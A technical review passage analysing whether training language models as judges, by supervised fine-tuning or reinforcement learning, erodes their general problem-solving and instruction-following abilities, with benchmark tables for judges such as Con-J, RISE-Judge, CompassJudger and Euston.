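Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen 2.5 3B, which they trained on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, once with SFT on text from other sources and once with GRPO without a KL penalty. They repeated this with many settings and compared runs that did equally well on the new task. The SFT models had lost much more on unrelated benchmarks, while the GRPO models had lost almost nothing. To explain the difference, the researchers measured drift as

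$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where π₀ is the starting model and π the trained one. The two models stand in the opposite order to the usual KL penalty, so the value is large when the trained model has become unlikely to write what the original would have written. This drift explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small image classifier and 71% in the language models.

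In the image classifier, SFT on the correct labels closest to what the network already predicted caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests that a training target close to the model's existing behaviour protects old abilities, and that reinforcement learning is one way to get such a target.

Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on more tasks. Their SFT data came from Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the training task and the average change on other tasks.

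| Model and training task | SFT, trained task | SFT, other tasks | GRPO, trained task | GRPO, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
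| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference in most cases, so the penalty is not what protected the other tasks.

The same experiments also tested rejection sampling, in which the starting model writes the training text and the researchers keep only the correct outputs. When the model wrote all the text once, before training, it still forgot a lot. Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after such training on MMLU, more than the 28.9 it lost by imitating the larger model. When the model wrote new text at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing. Perhaps a model that sees the same samples repeatedly starts to memorise them, and so moves away from the distribution they came from. A judge trained on one batch of its own filtered judgments may therefore have little protection against forgetting.

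### Replies from 2026

Later work has made reinforcement learning look less safe. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which handles images as well as text, on five recent and difficult tasks in succession. Its average on eleven other benchmarks fell from 59.5 to 44.9 with SFT, and less steeply, to between 50.9 and 53.1, with three forms of reinforcement learning. A judge usually goes through fewer stages of training, so its losses might be smaller.

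Shen and colleagues found that a model can forget how to solve some problems within a single training run, even when the set of problems is fixed. They collected successful solutions that a model had written during reinforcement learning and used them to fine-tune two copies of the starting model, one in the original order and one in shuffled order. For each test problem, they measured how far the final success rate fell below the best rate reached during training. In the programming test with Llama 3.2 3B, the average drop was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 after shuffling. The order matters because reinforcement learning keeps shifting to problems the model currently solves only some of the time, and the model gets worse at those it solved earlier. Average accuracy still rose in these runs, so a judge whose average on a mathematics test is unchanged could likewise have lost the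 ability to solve some problems.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) challenge the claim that a model's own text protects it more directly in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. They note that SFT and reinforcement learning differ in much more than the source of the text. They trained small models to match a larger model's token probabilities, and separately varied the source of the text, the measure of mismatch, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. At the lower learning rate, average accuracy on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, it dropped by 11.2 to 14.0 points, and the source of the text had a much smaller effect.

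This doesn't overturn the earlier results. Shenfeld and colleagues also varied the learning rate and still found a gap between the methods. Piskorz and colleagues trained the small model to match the larger one at every token, even in text the small model had written itself. It was therefore always learning another model's behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning only reweights the model's own. Piskorz and colleagues' results do show that a high learning rate can cause severe forgetting by itself, so comparing two judges trained at different rates is a poor way to draw conclusions about their training data.

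Drift also predicts forgetting less reliably than the first results suggested. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between drift and forgetting across their runs. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), which measures drift differently, describes two small runs with almost identical drift in which one model kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other kept 95%. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), more drift went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less forgetting on another, although each correlation is based on only six runs.

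Part of the trouble may be that researchers measure drift on the new task. Luo and colleagues prove that a model's drift on the old task limits how far its performance on that task can fall. Drift on the new task does not set such a limit unless the two tasks have similar inputs. They also found that a KL penalty on the new task made models learn less without reliably reducing forgetting. In judge training, a penalty computed on judging prompts may have the same weakness. Researchers use the new task because a model has too many old abilities to test. But a developer who wants a judge to stay good at mathematics can give the original model and the judge the same mathematics problems, and measure drift and accuracy on those.

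## Supervised judge training with and without general data

Early judge models learned from very uniform data. Their developers typically filled one or two prompt templates with thousands of questions and answers, then fine-tuned a model on verdicts from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or people. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four of these judges (JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus), which have 7 or 13 billion parameters, and concluded that fine-tuning had turned them into narrow classifiers.

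### Judges as narrow classifiers

The judges did well on the kind of grading they were trained on and badly on other kinds. Prometheus was trained to score one answer at a time. On its own test, its scores correlated at 0.86 with the reference scores, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. But when Huang and colleagues asked it to choose between two answers, its accuracy on JudgeLM's test was only 25%. Accuracy rose to 54% when they had Prometheus score each answer separately and then compared the scores, so much of the failure came from having to choose between the answers directly. JudgeLM had the opposite problem. It chose between two answers with 82% accuracy, but its scores for single answers correlated at only 0.40 with the reference scores.

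New instructions also had little effect on the judges. Auto-J scored 58% at detecting invented facts in answers when the prompt told it to look for them, and 60% with its usual prompt. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their old output format even when the prompt told them to explain before giving a verdict. A judge that always gives its verdict first can't work out the problem beforehand, however good it is at solving problems.

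Huang and colleagues trained three models on the same data to test whether such judges are really classifiers. The first was Vicuna 7B, which wrote its verdicts as text. The second was the same Vicuna with a classification layer in place of text output. The third was DeBERTa, a model about 20 times smaller that labels text instead of writing it. Their accuracies on JudgeLM's test were 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%, so the ability to write text apparently added almost nothing. The three models' verdicts also agreed with one another much more than with GPT-4's.

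These experiments show a loss of flexibility, but Huang and colleagues did not test whether the judges could still solve problems. They compared the judges with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not with the models the judges were trained from. PandaLM started from LLaMA, which had no instruction training, so it may never have been able to follow unfamiliar instructions.

### General benchmarks after judge training

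In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested problem-solving by running their own judge and two earlier ones, Con-J and RISE-Judge (the model Yu and colleagues trained), on six benchmarks that don't involve judging. The benchmarks include GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 questions from GPQA, and ArenaHard, in which a strong model grades the quality of replies to open-ended requests.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | ArenaHard |
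|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 55.4 | 34.9 | 6.7 | 12.6 | 73.2 | 47.9 |
| Con-J-7B | 44.7 | 27.3 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| RISE-Judge-7B | 51.6 | 32.3 | 6.7 | 12.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |
| CompassJudger-2-7B | 52.6 | 39.4 | 6.7 | 14.4 | 74.5 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 68.9 | 42.9 | 16.7 | 30.5 | 79.9 | 70.2 |
| RISE-Judge-32B | 67.9 | 42.9 | 6.7 | 27.5 | 62.9 | 61.5 |
| CompassJudger-2-32B | 69.2 | 50.5 | 16.7 | 25.2 | 79.5 | 83.3 |

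If Qwen2.5-Instruct is the right baseline, Con-J lost a great deal on every test. The 7B version of RISE-Judge is 3.9 points behind on MMLU-Pro but 29 points behind on IFEval, which tests instruction following. At 32B, the gaps are 1 point and 17 points. We would expect this pattern if the problem lies mostly in the form of the replies.

Some of the other differences are too small to interpret. On AIME, RISE-Judge-32B scored 6.7 against 16.7, a difference of three problems. Two equally good models would differ by that much at least a quarter of the time. RISE-Judge-7B answered five fewer GPQA questions correctly than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and solved the same number of programming problems. Its deficits on MMLU-Pro and IFEval, by contrast, are far too large to be due to chance.

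### The models the judges started from

The bigger problem is the baseline, because only CompassJudger-2 started from Qwen2.5-Instruct. In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) built Con-J from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an older and weaker model. Qwen's developers published scores for that model in *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) and its ArenaHard score in *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).

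| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the baseline in the comparison | Con-J | Qwen2-7B-Instruct, Con-J's real starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 55.4 | 44.7 | 44.1 |
| IFEval | 73.2 | 54.9 | 54.7 |
| ArenaHard | 47.9 | 23.5 | 25.0 |
| GPQA | 34.9 | 27.3 | 34.3 |

Con-J's apparent losses of 11, 18 and 24 points on the first three tests almost disappear when it is compared with its starting model, shown in the last column. The scores in that column come from a different laboratory, so small differences mean little. Both laboratories tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Qwen's developers reported 56.3 on MMLU-Pro and 52.0 on ArenaHard, about 1 and 4 points more than Zhang and colleagues found. Con-J's scores on these two tests differ from its starting model's by less than that.

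GPQA is the exception, with a drop of 7 points. The Qwen2 report labels its baseline score only "GPQA", so that score may cover different questions from the Diamond set. Even if both scores cover the same 198 questions, the drop is only about 14 answers. It could reflect a real loss of ability in science, but one small test with an uncertain baseline is weak evidence of that.

Con-J's near-complete recovery is surprising because Ye and colleagues describe no general data in its training. They had the starting model write eight judgments of each pair of answers and sorted them into right and wrong. If all eight agreed, there was no contrast to learn from, so they also told the model which answer was better, once truthfully and once falsely, and had it write a judgment to match each time. They then trained it with DPO on pairs of right and wrong judgments, plus an SFT term with a weight of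 one in a million. This improved its judging a lot, raising accuracy on the "Chat Hard" part of RewardBench from 44.8% to 79.6%.

Con-J may have benefited from learning entirely from its own text, although Chen and colleagues found that a single batch of such text gave little protection under SFT. DPO may behave differently because it rewards the contrast between two judgments and pushes the model less to reproduce either one. In Ye and colleagues' comparison, a version trained only to imitate correct judgments barely improved as a judge. Its accuracy on mathematics pairs rose from 63.4% to 64.2%, compared with 85.0% for the version trained with DPO.

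Con-J's better verdicts did not always come from better mathematics. In one example, soldiers lay 350 metres of a 2,000-metre line on each of the first three days, and the task is to work out how much they must lay on each of the remaining two. One answer miscalculates 2,000 − 1,050 as 1,400 and gets 700 metres, while the other correctly gets 475. Con-J picked the correct answer but described the wrong one as accurate and based its preference on presentation. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the written reasons and found that they became more correct during training but less consistent with the verdicts. They suspect this is because the labels only marked which answer was better.

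RISE-Judge's baseline is wrong for another reason. RISE-Judge was trained from Qwen2.5-Base, which had no assistant training, so its low IFEval score may be because it never learned to follow exact instructions, rather than because judge training weakened that ability. The same explanation may apply to its smaller deficit on MMLU-Pro. Scores for the base model would show which explanation is right, but neither group published them alongside the judge's.

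The starting model may matter more than the general data. Con-J started from an assistant, used no general data that Ye and colleagues mention, and kept its IFEval score. RISE-Judge started from a base model, used some general data, and ended up far behind the assistant version. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two judges also learned from different text by different methods. But a developer who starts with an assistant already has instruction following and only has to preserve it.

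CompassJudger-2 gives the cleanest before-and-after comparison. The 7B version lost 2.9 points on MMLU-Pro, about 350 questions, and matched or beat its starting model on the other five tests. The 32B version gained slightly on MMLU-Pro and answered 15 more GPQA questions correctly, but solved nine fewer programming problems. IFEval scores changed by little more than a point at either size. Judge training with this recipe therefore did at most modest damage to problem solving. It also raised the 7B model's JudgeBench score from 23%, about the level of guessing, to 63%.

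### Why Yu and colleagues found no loss

Yu and colleagues compared RISE-Judge-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and found them about equal. They also tested CompassJudger-1, the predecessor of Zhang and colleagues' judge.

| Test | RISE-Judge-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | CompassJudger-1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 82.4 | 83.1 | 83.4 |
| CMMLU (knowledge, in Chinese) | 83.6 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
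| C-Eval (knowledge, in Chinese) | 83.4 | 82.3 | 81.1 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 81.2 | 81.2 | 80.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.4 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| AlignBench (chat, out of 10) | 7.31 | 7.41 | 7.50 |
| MT-Bench (chat, out of 10) | 8.89 | 8.82 | 8.63 |
| Average, out of 100 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 82.7 |

This is compatible with the results from Zhang and colleagues, because the two groups mostly measured different things. Both found small differences in knowledge and reasoning. The large deficit that Zhang and colleagues found was in instruction following, which Yu and colleagues did not test separately. RISE-Judge's higher average comes entirely from the two Chinese knowledge tests. Without them, it would average 83.4, compared with 83.8 for the Instruct model.

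The two groups disagree somewhat about chat. RISE-Judge-32B is 9 points behind on ArenaHard but level on AlignBench and MT-Bench. Yu and colleagues used only the first turn of each MT-Bench conversation, and both models scored nearly 9 out of 10, which leaves little room for a difference. GSM8K has a similar problem, since strong models solve over 90% of it. The GSM8K results are good evidence that RISE-Judge can do school mathematics, but little evidence of how well it solves hard problems.

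A judge that follows instructions poorly can be less useful even if its verdicts are accurate. Zhang and colleagues had three chat models revise their answers after reading critiques by RISE-Judge-7B or CompassJudger-2-7B, then averaged each model's scores on three chat tests. RISE-Judge's critiques left one model's average almost unchanged and lowered the other two by about 2 points. CompassJudger-2's critiques raised all three averages by 1 to 3 points. In one published example, a user asked for a winter poem without the word "snow", and RISE-Judge suggested adding a line that contained it.

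### Does judge training raise general ability?

Yu and colleagues argue that learning to judge improved RISE-Judge's general abilities rather than just preserving them. They trained it from a base model on only about 40,000 examples, yet it performed about as well as an assistant with far more training. Their explanation is that judging requires step-by-step analysis and criticism, which also help in solving problems. They repeat the claim in the November 2025 version of their paper.

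The idea is plausible because a judgment of a mathematics answer often contains a correct solution, so a model that learns to write such judgments also practises mathematics. But the experiment can't separate this effect from several others.

Yu and colleagues included ordinary chat as a fifth of the training data to prevent forgetting. If this ratio held in the SFT stage, the 32B judge saw about 4,000 ordinary questions with answers. That is not many, but it could have taught a capable base model much of what it needed to answer chat requests. Yu and colleagues never trained a version without these examples, so they can't tell how much the judging data contributed.

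Most of the relevant knowledge also came from the base model. Five of the seven tests have fixed answers, and a base model can do well on such tests before it is trained as an assistant. Yu and colleagues would have needed the base model's scores to show an improvement.

GPT-4o wrote the judgments in the SFT examples, so RISE-Judge may have learned better reasoning by copying a strong model. In that case, worked solutions from GPT-4o might have helped as much as judgments, or more.

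A better experiment would train one copy of the base model on judging data alone and measure whether it gets better at solving problems. Comparing it with a second copy trained on GPT-4o's solutions to the same problems would show whether judgments provide any benefit that solutions don't.

In one experiment, Yu and colleagues applied only their DPO stage to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which raised its RewardBench score from 87.0 to 91.8. The DPO examples were all judgments, so testing this model on mathematics before and after training would have measured the effect of judging data alone. To save on costs, however, they tested the models in these experiments only on RewardBench.

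Cao, Lam and colleagues (2024) had already suggested in *CompassJudger-1* that judging data could improve reasoning and instruction following, but they reported no measurements of this. Zhang and colleagues infer from CompassJudger-2's gains that judging and general ability can strengthen each other. But their judge was also trained on general data, and it learned from judgments written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model than either version of the judge. Its improvement on ArenaHard might come from learning to judge, from the general data or from imitating the larger model.

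### Mixing recipes

The judges differ in how much general data they used and in what else their training contained.

| Judge | Starting model | Judging data | General data | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | The model's own judgments | None described | DPO with a very small SFT term |
| CompassJudger-1 | Qwen2.5 | Critiques and reward data, in a ratio of 1:3 | One fifth | SFT on about 900,000 examples |
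| RISE-Judge-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Base | GPT-4o's judgments, then the model's own | About one fifth | SFT on 20,000 examples, then DPO on 20,000 |
| CompassJudger-2 | Qwen2.5-Instruct | Judgments mostly from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Reused from CompassJudger-1 | SFT with an extra term for the verdict |

Cao and colleagues give the CompassJudger-1 recipe as critique, reward and general data in the ratio 1:3:1. Critique data contains written reasons. Reward data consists of pairs of answers with the better one labelled, usually without reasons, though they generated critiques for some of it, particularly in mathematics and reasoning. At this ratio, about 180,000 of 900,000 examples are general. These came from data that their laboratory used to fine-tune its own assistant models.

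Zhang and colleagues replaced much of the judging data for CompassJudger-2. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write new judgments to replace those from outdated models, and kept only the new ones that agreed with human labels. For reward data, they had the model write eight judgments of each example and applied rejection sampling. They also added judgments of answers to questions from existing tests, including GSM8K and MMLU, and judgments that followed a stated style preference. They kept CompassJudger-1's general data because they took earlier work on that model and on DeepSeek-GRM, another generative judge, as evidence that such data preserves the ability to generalise.

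The large gain on JudgeBench may come partly from familiar questions. Zhang and colleagues cite the MMLU-Pro paper as the source of their MMLU questions, and JudgeBench takes some of its questions from MMLU-Pro, so the two sets may overlap. Singh and colleagues found that judges improve more on familiar questions than on new ones.

CompassJudger-2 also has an unusual loss. To give the verdict more weight than it has in ordinary SFT, Zhang and colleagues added a penalty at its position:

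$$\max\Big(0,\; \gamma - \log \pi_\theta(v^+\mid x, y_{<k}) + \log \pi_\theta(v^-\mid x, y_{<k})\Big)$$

Here v⁺ is the right verdict, v⁻ a wrong one, and y_<k the written reasoning before the verdict. CompassJudger-2 sets γ to 10, so the penalty disappears only when the right verdict is about 22,000 times as probable as the wrong one. The penalty raised the average score on four judging tests from 69.9 to 72.1, with about two thirds of the gain coming from one test. Such strong pressure on a single token could conceivably encourage the model to write verdicts where they don't belong. The model's IFEval scores show no sign of this, perhaps because the general data counteracts it.

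### Too many bare verdicts

Before deciding on their recipe, Cao and colleagues trained versions of their 7B judge with different proportions of reward data. They tested each version on RewardBench and on their own benchmark, JudgerBench.

| Share of reward data | RewardBench | JudgerBench |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.810 | 0.633 |
| 33% | 0.812 | 0.646 |
| 50% | 0.823 | 0.665 |
| 66% | 0.831 | 0.697 |
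| 75% | 0.833 | 0.612 |
| 83% | 0.834 | 0.438 |

Increasing reward data up to 66% improved both scores. Beyond that, the RewardBench score still rose slightly, but the JudgerBench score fell sharply. A difference between the tests may explain this. RewardBench only requires the judge to pick the better answer, while half of the JudgerBench score comes from tasks taken from four existing chat benchmarks, each with its own grading instructions and output format. The finished 7B judge scored 0.697 overall on JudgerBench, and would have scored 0.29 if it had failed those tasks completely. The JudgerBench score of 0.438 is therefore roughly consistent with a judge that can still choose between answers but often can't follow the format.

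Cao and colleagues give an example of this kind of failure in another judge, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B. Its task was to compare two chord progressions by first writing its own, then explaining its assessment and choosing one of five grades. GPT-4o did all of this and slightly preferred B. The Skywork judge replied only with the code for A, which was not one of the five grades.

A judge with this habit gets no benefit from its solving ability when judging, but it may still have the ability. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the 70-billion-parameter Skywork critic scored 92.1% on GSM8K, and a judge that had generally stopped writing out its reasoning would probably have done worse. This is only a hint, because this critic may not share the smaller model's habit, and Yu and colleagues give no score for the model it was trained from.

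In the experiment on reward data, a developer who had tested only on RewardBench would have chosen the 83% mixture, which was the worst of the six on JudgerBench. It is equally hard to choose the right amount of general data from judging scores alone, because those scores may hardly change when other abilities do.

### Taking out the general data

Cao and colleagues also trained their 7B judge with and without general data.

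| Test | Without general data | With general data |
|---|---|---|
| Judging | 0.693 | 0.697 |
| AlignBench | 0.590 | 0.624 |
| ArenaHard | 0.487 | 0.562 |
| FoFo (following a required format) | 0.750 | 0.740 |
| WildBench (requests from real users) | −0.071 | 0.015 |
| Published chat average | 0.490 | 0.528 |

The published chat averages appear to include the judging score as a fifth item. The four chat tests alone average 0.439 without general data and 0.485 with it, so the improvement in chat is slightly larger than the published averages show. Three of the four tests improved, with the largest gains on ArenaHard and WildBench.

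Cao and colleagues conclude that general data preserves general abilities and improves judging. The evidence for better judging is thin, since a gain of 0.004 from one pair of training runs could easily be noise. But the general data did no visible harm to judging, which matters because general examples take up training time that a developer could have used for more judgments.

The FoFo result counts slightly against the idea that general data protects instruction following. The score fell by a point when Cao and colleagues added general data, although such a small change could be noise. Both versions' training data already included critiques and varied judging prompts, which may have been enough to keep the model flexible. Huang and colleagues trained their narrow judges on much less varied data, so general data might have helped those judges more.

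None of these four tests mainly measures problem solving, so this experiment can't show whether general data preserves ability in mathematics or programming. Zhang and colleagues removed the general data from CompassJudger-2's training and tested the result more broadly, on both chat and problems with fixed answers. They found that general data mainly maintained general ability and had very little effect on judging. This agrees with Cao and colleagues' measurements and fits the idea that general data and judging data affect largely separate abilities.

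Zhang and colleagues also tried removing the training judgments they had produced from reward data by rejection sampling. Judging became clearly worse, as expected. Including these judgments had also improved GPQA and ArenaHard scores, which is the best evidence in these experiments that judging data can help with solving. But the judgments came from a 72-billion-parameter model, and GPQA Diamond is a small test. The gain may come mostly from learning the stronger model's reasoning rather than from learning to judge.

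The experiments with general data don't establish which examples in it preserve the ability to solve problems. Yu and colleagues used ordinary chat, but Cao and colleagues took theirs from the training data of a general assistant, which probably includes some mathematics and programming. If those problems preserve the ability, a judge trained with only chat as its general data might still lose it. Separating the effect of the problems from that of chat would require adding only problems with checkable answers, as in the training of Libra-RM.

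## Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone

In supervised judge training, the model often copies judgments from a stronger model, so any change in its problem solving may come from the copied reasoning. Reinforcement learning avoids this complication, because the model learns from its own judgments. Several groups have trained models this way without any solving data and then tested them on ordinary problems. The results range from a loss of 29 points on AIME to gains on nine of ten tests.

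### A judge of true and false theorems

Cheng and colleagues built Euston because reasoning models tend to comply when asked to prove a false theorem. They started from DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, and collected mathematical statements from research papers posted between 2010 and 2025. The generator GraphSynth then wrote a false version of each statement, changing as little as possible. This produced 6,052 statements in 3,026 true-false pairs.

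GRPO training made a single pass through these statements, in 189 steps of 32 statements each. The model wrote eight judgments of each statement, and a judgment was rewarded only if its label was correct. The KL weight was low, at 0.001, so the model could move far from its starting point. The table compares the starting model with Euston and with a pilot, an earlier run of the same recipe on a smaller set of statements. The first five rows come from 400 new statements, half of them true.

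| | Starting model | Pilot | Euston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 29.5% | 56.8% | 63.8% |
| No readable verdict | 38.0% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| Right verdicts, among those given | 47.6% | 60.1% | 63.9% |
| False statements called false | 38.0% | 64.5% | 79.0% |
| True statements called false | 38.5% | 45.5% | 51.5% |
| AIME 2026 | 69.2% | 40.0% | 65.0% |

Euston judges better than the starting model, but about half of its 34-point gain comes from giving verdicts where the starting model gave none. When the starting model did give a verdict, it was about as accurate as chance. Euston is more accurate than chance, but it still rejects half of all true statements.

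On AIME, Euston lost 4.2 points (95% confidence interval −10.8 to +2.5) and the pilot lost 29.2. Nothing Cheng and colleagues measured during training distinguished the two runs, since both improved at the rewarded task. A developer who watched only the reward could have released the pilot without knowing that it had lost much of its ability to solve problems.

### Unfinished answers

The size of Euston's loss on AIME depends on whether attempts cut off at the 32,768-token limit count as wrong (the lower bound) or are excluded from the average (the upper bound). The published percentages imply the following counts for the 120 attempts each model made.

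| | Starting model | Euston |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 83 | 78 |
| Wrong | 6 | 32 |
| Unfinished | 31 | 10 |
| Lower bound | 69.2% | 65.0% |
| Upper bound | 89.5% | 71.3% |

Euston finished 21 more attempts than the starting model but got five fewer right. In effect, it replaced missing answers with wrong ones. For someone who can't check the answers, the starting model might well be better by more than the 4-point gap suggests.

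Cheng and colleagues report a loss of 13.0 points among completed answers (confidence interval 4.9 to 21.9). The two upper bounds in the table are 18 points apart. The smaller figure, 13.0, may cover only problems that both models finished at least once, which would be a fairer comparison.

The upper bound overstates the ability of a model that often runs out of tokens, because the attempts it finishes are mostly the ones it finds easy. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), a model with a limit of 10,000 tokens got 96.5% of its finished AIME attempts right and 11.5% of the others. On the five hardest problems of each exam, all 18 finished attempts were right and all 41 unfinished ones were wrong. A model that went on to answer those problems would have a lower upper bound even if it had lost no ability.

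The lower bound has the opposite fault, because it counts slow attempts as wrong. A longer limit would probably help the starting model more than Euston, since the starting model has three times as many unfinished attempts. If a third of each model's unfinished attempts eventually reached the right answer, the starting model would score 78% and Euston 68%, a loss of 10 points instead of 4.

The starting model also runs out of tokens unusually often. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), eight other models ran out in 0.3% to 11% of AIME attempts at the same limit, compared with 26% here. On MATH-500, a set of easier problems, the figure was below 1% for all eight. A before-and-after test on easier problems would therefore avoid most of the difficulty, but it might miss a loss that affects only hard problems. The effect of a token limit can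 differ greatly between the two sets. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), with a limit of about 1,000 tokens, one model still solved 49% of MATH-500, while all six models scored zero on AIME.

Euston's readiness to answer probably comes from its training. Judgments were limited to 16,384 tokens, fewer than the starting model's median reply of 19,217 tokens in testing. A judgment that ran past the limit had no verdict and received no reward, so training encouraged the model to stop in time. The habit seems to have carried over to AIME.

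AIME is also a small test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that random variation in sampling could move a model's score on the 2024 problems by up to 15 points between runs. Averaging four attempts at each problem reduces this variation, but Euston's results are still compatible with a true loss of 10 points. The pilot's loss of 29 points is too large for sampling variation to explain. Truncated replies may account for some of it, because the pilot's median reply grew to 24,556 tokens. Cheng and colleagues give no upper bound for the pilot, so it is unclear whether the model reached wrong answers or ran out of tokens.

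### Did better data protect Euston?

Cheng and colleagues think that whether a model loses mathematical ability when trained as a judge depends on the quality of the false statements it is shown. If they are crude, the model can earn rewards by picking up on odd wording or by being generally sceptical, but if they are well made, it has to work out whether each statement is true.

This is plausible in general, but it fits the two runs poorly. GraphSynth produced the false statements for both, so the known difference is how many there were, not how they were made. A larger set might still make surface patterns harder to exploit. But Cheng and colleagues don't give the size of the smaller set, and if the pilot also made a single pass over its data, it had fewer updates than Euston and still lost far more.

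The pilot doesn't appear to have been especially sceptical either. Of the verdicts each model gave, 62% were "false" for the starting model, 58% for the pilot and 65% for Euston. If scepticism towards statements caused the damage, it should have been worse in Euston. The pilot may instead have become sceptical of its own work, which would fit its longer replies, but Cheng and colleagues did not test whether it abandoned correct solutions.

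They also compared GraphSynth with Evol-Instruct, a method that rewrites statements through repeated prompting, and GRPO with supervised fine-tuning. Evol-Instruct raised judging accuracy by only about 10 points, and fine-tuning on the GraphSynth pairs raised it by about 5. These numbers are approximate because the original evaluation files were lost and the researchers reconstructed the results from logs. More importantly, the comparisons cover only judging and include no AIME scores, so they can't show that better data protects problem solving.

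Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they trained only one model on each amount of data, so ordinary variation between runs could account for the difference. They also chose which model to release after seeing the results. The results suggest that this recipe can cause severe damage, but nobody seems to know yet how often it does or what prevents it.

### A judge of solutions

In January 2026, Duo, Li and colleagues reported a much better outcome in *JudgeRLVR*. They suspected that a model which first learned to recognise good solutions would later find them with less trial and error. They started with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which they had fine-tuned on worked reasoning. This model and a smaller one each wrote eight solutions to each of 113,000 mathematics problems. Duo and colleagues kept equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each problem, and showed the judge only the final write-up, without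 the long reasoning trace behind it.

They compared the starting model with four ways of training it, all using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The first was ordinary RLVR on solving problems for 250 steps. The main method used 145 steps of judging, then 105 steps of solving. Another version stopped after the judging stage, and the last replaced that stage with an equal mixture of judging and solving, followed by the solving stage.

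| Test | Starting model | Solving only | Judging only | Judging, then solving | Mixture, then solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 85.7 | 86.3 | 87.0 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 74.1 | 77.0 | 76.3 | 78.7 | 79.7 |
| MATH-500 | 97.4 | 98.0 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| HMMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.1 | 60.8 | 61.5 | 70.0 | 69.0 |
| BeyondAIME (competition mathematics) | 55.5 | 58.3 | 57.3 | 63.9 | 63.4 |
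| **Mathematics average** | 74.0 | 76.1 | 75.9 | 79.8 | 79.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 63.0 | 61.2 | 66.9 | 66.4 | 63.7 |
| IFEval | 80.6 | 79.9 | 85.9 | 86.4 | 80.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.4 | 58.2 | 61.4 | 63.9 | 56.4 |
| MMLU-Redux (knowledge) | 86.8 | 85.4 | 87.4 | 87.0 | 87.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 84.6 | 83.6 | 87.3 | 86.8 | 87.4 |
| **Average elsewhere** | 74.5 | 73.7 | 77.8 | 78.1 | 75.0 |

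The judging-only model improved on the starting model in nine of the ten tests and lost 0.2 points, or one question, on the other, MATH-500. Duo and colleagues describe it as clearly degraded on several tests, but they are comparing it with the model that went on to practise solving. The judging-only model nearly matched ordinary solving RLVR on mathematics, with fewer steps, and beat it by 4 points on the other tests.

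The paper's remark that training on judging alone makes solutions longer also holds only in comparison with the full method. The judging-only model used an average of 22,400 tokens on the mathematics tests, compared with 14,800 for the full method, but the starting model already used about the same number, 22,600.

Each column is a single training run and several of the gains are small, but nine gains out of ten are hard to dismiss. If judging had no effect and the tests were independent, at least nine gains would occur by luck about 1% of the time. The tests aren't fully independent, because one lucky run could raise several scores together, but a substantial loss masked by luck seems unlikely.

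The judging stage also changed how the model wrote. As this stage went on, the starting model assigned less and less probability to the sampled outputs. With ordinary solving RLVR, that probability was about the same at the end as at the beginning. The link Shenfeld and colleagues found between drift and forgetting suggests that the judging-only model was at greater risk of forgetting, yet it improved more outside mathematics than the model trained on solving. The comparison is rough, because Duo and colleagues sampled only ten outputs per step, and judgments naturally read differently from solutions.

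### Mixing in the first stage

The mixture did as well as judging followed by solving on mathematics, but fell 3 points behind on the other tests, almost entirely because of IFEval, LiveCodeBench and GPQA. On those three it scored close to the starting model or slightly above it, so the gap reflects a lack of improvement more than damage to these abilities.

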